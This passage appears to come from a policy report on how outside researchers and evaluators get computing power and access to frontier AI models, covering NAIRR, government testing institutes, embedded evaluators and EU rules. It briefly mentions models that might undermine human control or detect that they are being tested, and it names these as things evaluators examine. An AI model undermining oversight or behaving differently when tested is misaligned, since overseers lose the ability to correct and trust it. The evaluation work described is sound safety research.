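Future open releases depend on politics. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised a public letter opposing the limits. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban, Masnick reports. Limits could not erase the copies researchers already have, but those copies would fall further behind newer models over time.

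### Public computing

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free computing time. The government runs it with companies that donate hardware, software and credits. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* says NAIRR can support training on hundreds of GPUs and also provides credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre in San Diego to run the scheme (Bruch, 2026).

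Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the scheme's total capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. If that figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, it equals the output of about 3,800 H100s running at full speed. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s in 2024 to train its largest Llama 3 model, and the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table uses 33% of full speed, as the earlier estimates did.

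| Computing resource | GPUs | Time to repeat Meta's 2024 run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster | 16,384 | 12 weeks |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 8 months |
| All of NAIRR | equal to about 3,800 | 12 months |
| University of Utah's new machine | 264 | 14 years |

The comparison makes the public machines look more competitive than they are, because the leading companies have built much larger clusters since 2024. These companies have also mostly stopped publishing how many chips they use for a training run.

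No project gets the whole of NAIRR. It has served some 900 teams in about two and a half years, and if all of them shared it equally at once, each would have about four H100s. Its chips are also spread across many sites, and engineers cannot easily split one training run between sites. Even so, a project awarded 256 H100s for a month could do about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training, enough for nine models like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. NAIRR can therefore support experiments that control the training data of a smaller model, but not of a frontier-scale one.

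Britain's equivalent of NAIRR, the AI Research Resource, has most of its capacity in one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. In principle, its managers could give one project more computing power than NAIRR has in total. But they would have to make many other users wait, the same choice OpenAI's leaders had to make for GPT-3.

The National Deep Inference Fabric helps researchers study the internals of large models they cannot afford to run. Northeastern University leads the project with $9 million from the National Science Foundation. The service keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs, so many people can use one copy of a model. A researcher sends a short program specifying which activations to record or change, and the service runs it and returns the results.

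This takes far less hardware than training. The 671-billion-parameter model that does not fit on eight H100s would fit on one of the 33 computers in the University of Utah's machine, because each has eight newer GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece. But even with enough chips, the Fabric cannot offer the same service for GPT or Claude unless their owners share the parameters.

### Testing by government institutes

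Britain's AI Security Institute and a small centre in the US Commerce Department test some companies' models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites their work with OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of access that goes deeper than queries. Both bodies can also keep classified information secret, which makes it easier for a company to let them test its models for dangerous abilities. A professor can benefit from this access only by working with one of them or reading what it publishes.

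Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute was about to lose early access to the two companies' new models in September 2026. The US government had asked American developers not to share them before release. It dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. Britain had one of the most experienced testing teams in the world, but the team's access depended on private companies and a foreign government.

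The American centre is less independent than its formal status suggests. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process in which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them by September. According to Fortune, outsiders did not know which models the rules covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Researchers cannot apply to become partners because the conditions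 are secret.

### Working inside a company

Anthropic runs four-month fellowships in safety research. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. At $2.74 an hour for each H100 GPU, the computing money pays for seven or eight running continuously. Over four months, it would be just enough for one training run like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. But Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use open models and public interfaces, so a fellowship provides money and guidance more than access to models that aren't public.

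In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing organisations, replied with a list of conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the Forum asked for the tools and data that a company's own assessors use, contact with its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. Geoffrey Hinton was among those who signed the list.

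The evaluators wanted to work inside the companies because tests of a finished model come too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a final test could not have caught a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested. And some risks depend on the company, for example on whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff.

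In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would send six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They would examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if the model tried. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Nobody could answer these questions from outside OpenAI, because the work requires training records and saved versions of unreleased models.

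OpenAI keeps considerable control over what Apollo can publish under their agreement. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that such limited access did not fulfil Altman's promise.

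The right to describe what is missing has already proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what Anthropic had removed.

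Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, then wrote to Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December and refused to give the committee the full report. White confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that METR saw evidence for it, but they must trust METR's reading of that evidence.

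### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power to examine models than any outside researcher has. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these rules. A professor could serve as one of the Commission's experts but cannot demand access for their own project.

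The Act's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly met the proposals for protecting testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, in some cases including versions with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

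The code leaves much for the companies to interpret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that it asks for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice. The paper proposes levels of access that specify what an evaluator may see and do, and argues that deeper access would make tests less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also found that evaluators usually had limited access, information and time. A right to test a model for a few days through an ordinary interface would meet few of Casper's demands.

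### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies use some of their best models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. Such a model may write the company's code, produce training data or test other models. A fault in it could affect the next model before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Outside researchers cannot query or download an unreleased model, or reproduce it with any amount of public computing.

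*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on these models. Most AI rules take effect around a model's release. The EU Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A 2025 California law requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but summaries of those assessments go to a state office. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with American nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

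*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies may release fewer of their best models to keep an advantage over competitors. Outside researchers would then have fewer strong models to query, and the models that most affect AI development would stay inside the companies.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to its most capable internal model and let it read the model's full written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had to approve any non-public details in the public one. Other researchers can learn from the public report but cannot check its findings or try a different experiment.

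Companies give several reasons for such limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious users, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Wider access also makes leaks more likely and takes up employees' time. About METR's assessment, Anthropic added that the missing details could speed up other developers. If so, publishing them might also increase the dangers the assessment was meant to measure.

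Most of these concerns are reasons to grant access carefully rather than refuse it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved may discuss. Other industries separate duties so that no one person sees everything. Trade secrets are harder to handle because the company decides what is too sensitive and may also benefit from hiding it. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could check METR's reading of the evidence without making the evidence public.

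That would still leave evaluators dependent on the company they are studying. Donations fund METR, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked a report could honour its agreement and then decline to sign another. The Forum's demand for protection from retaliation addresses this danger, but a promise would protect evaluators less than a legal right of access.

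In early December, the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.
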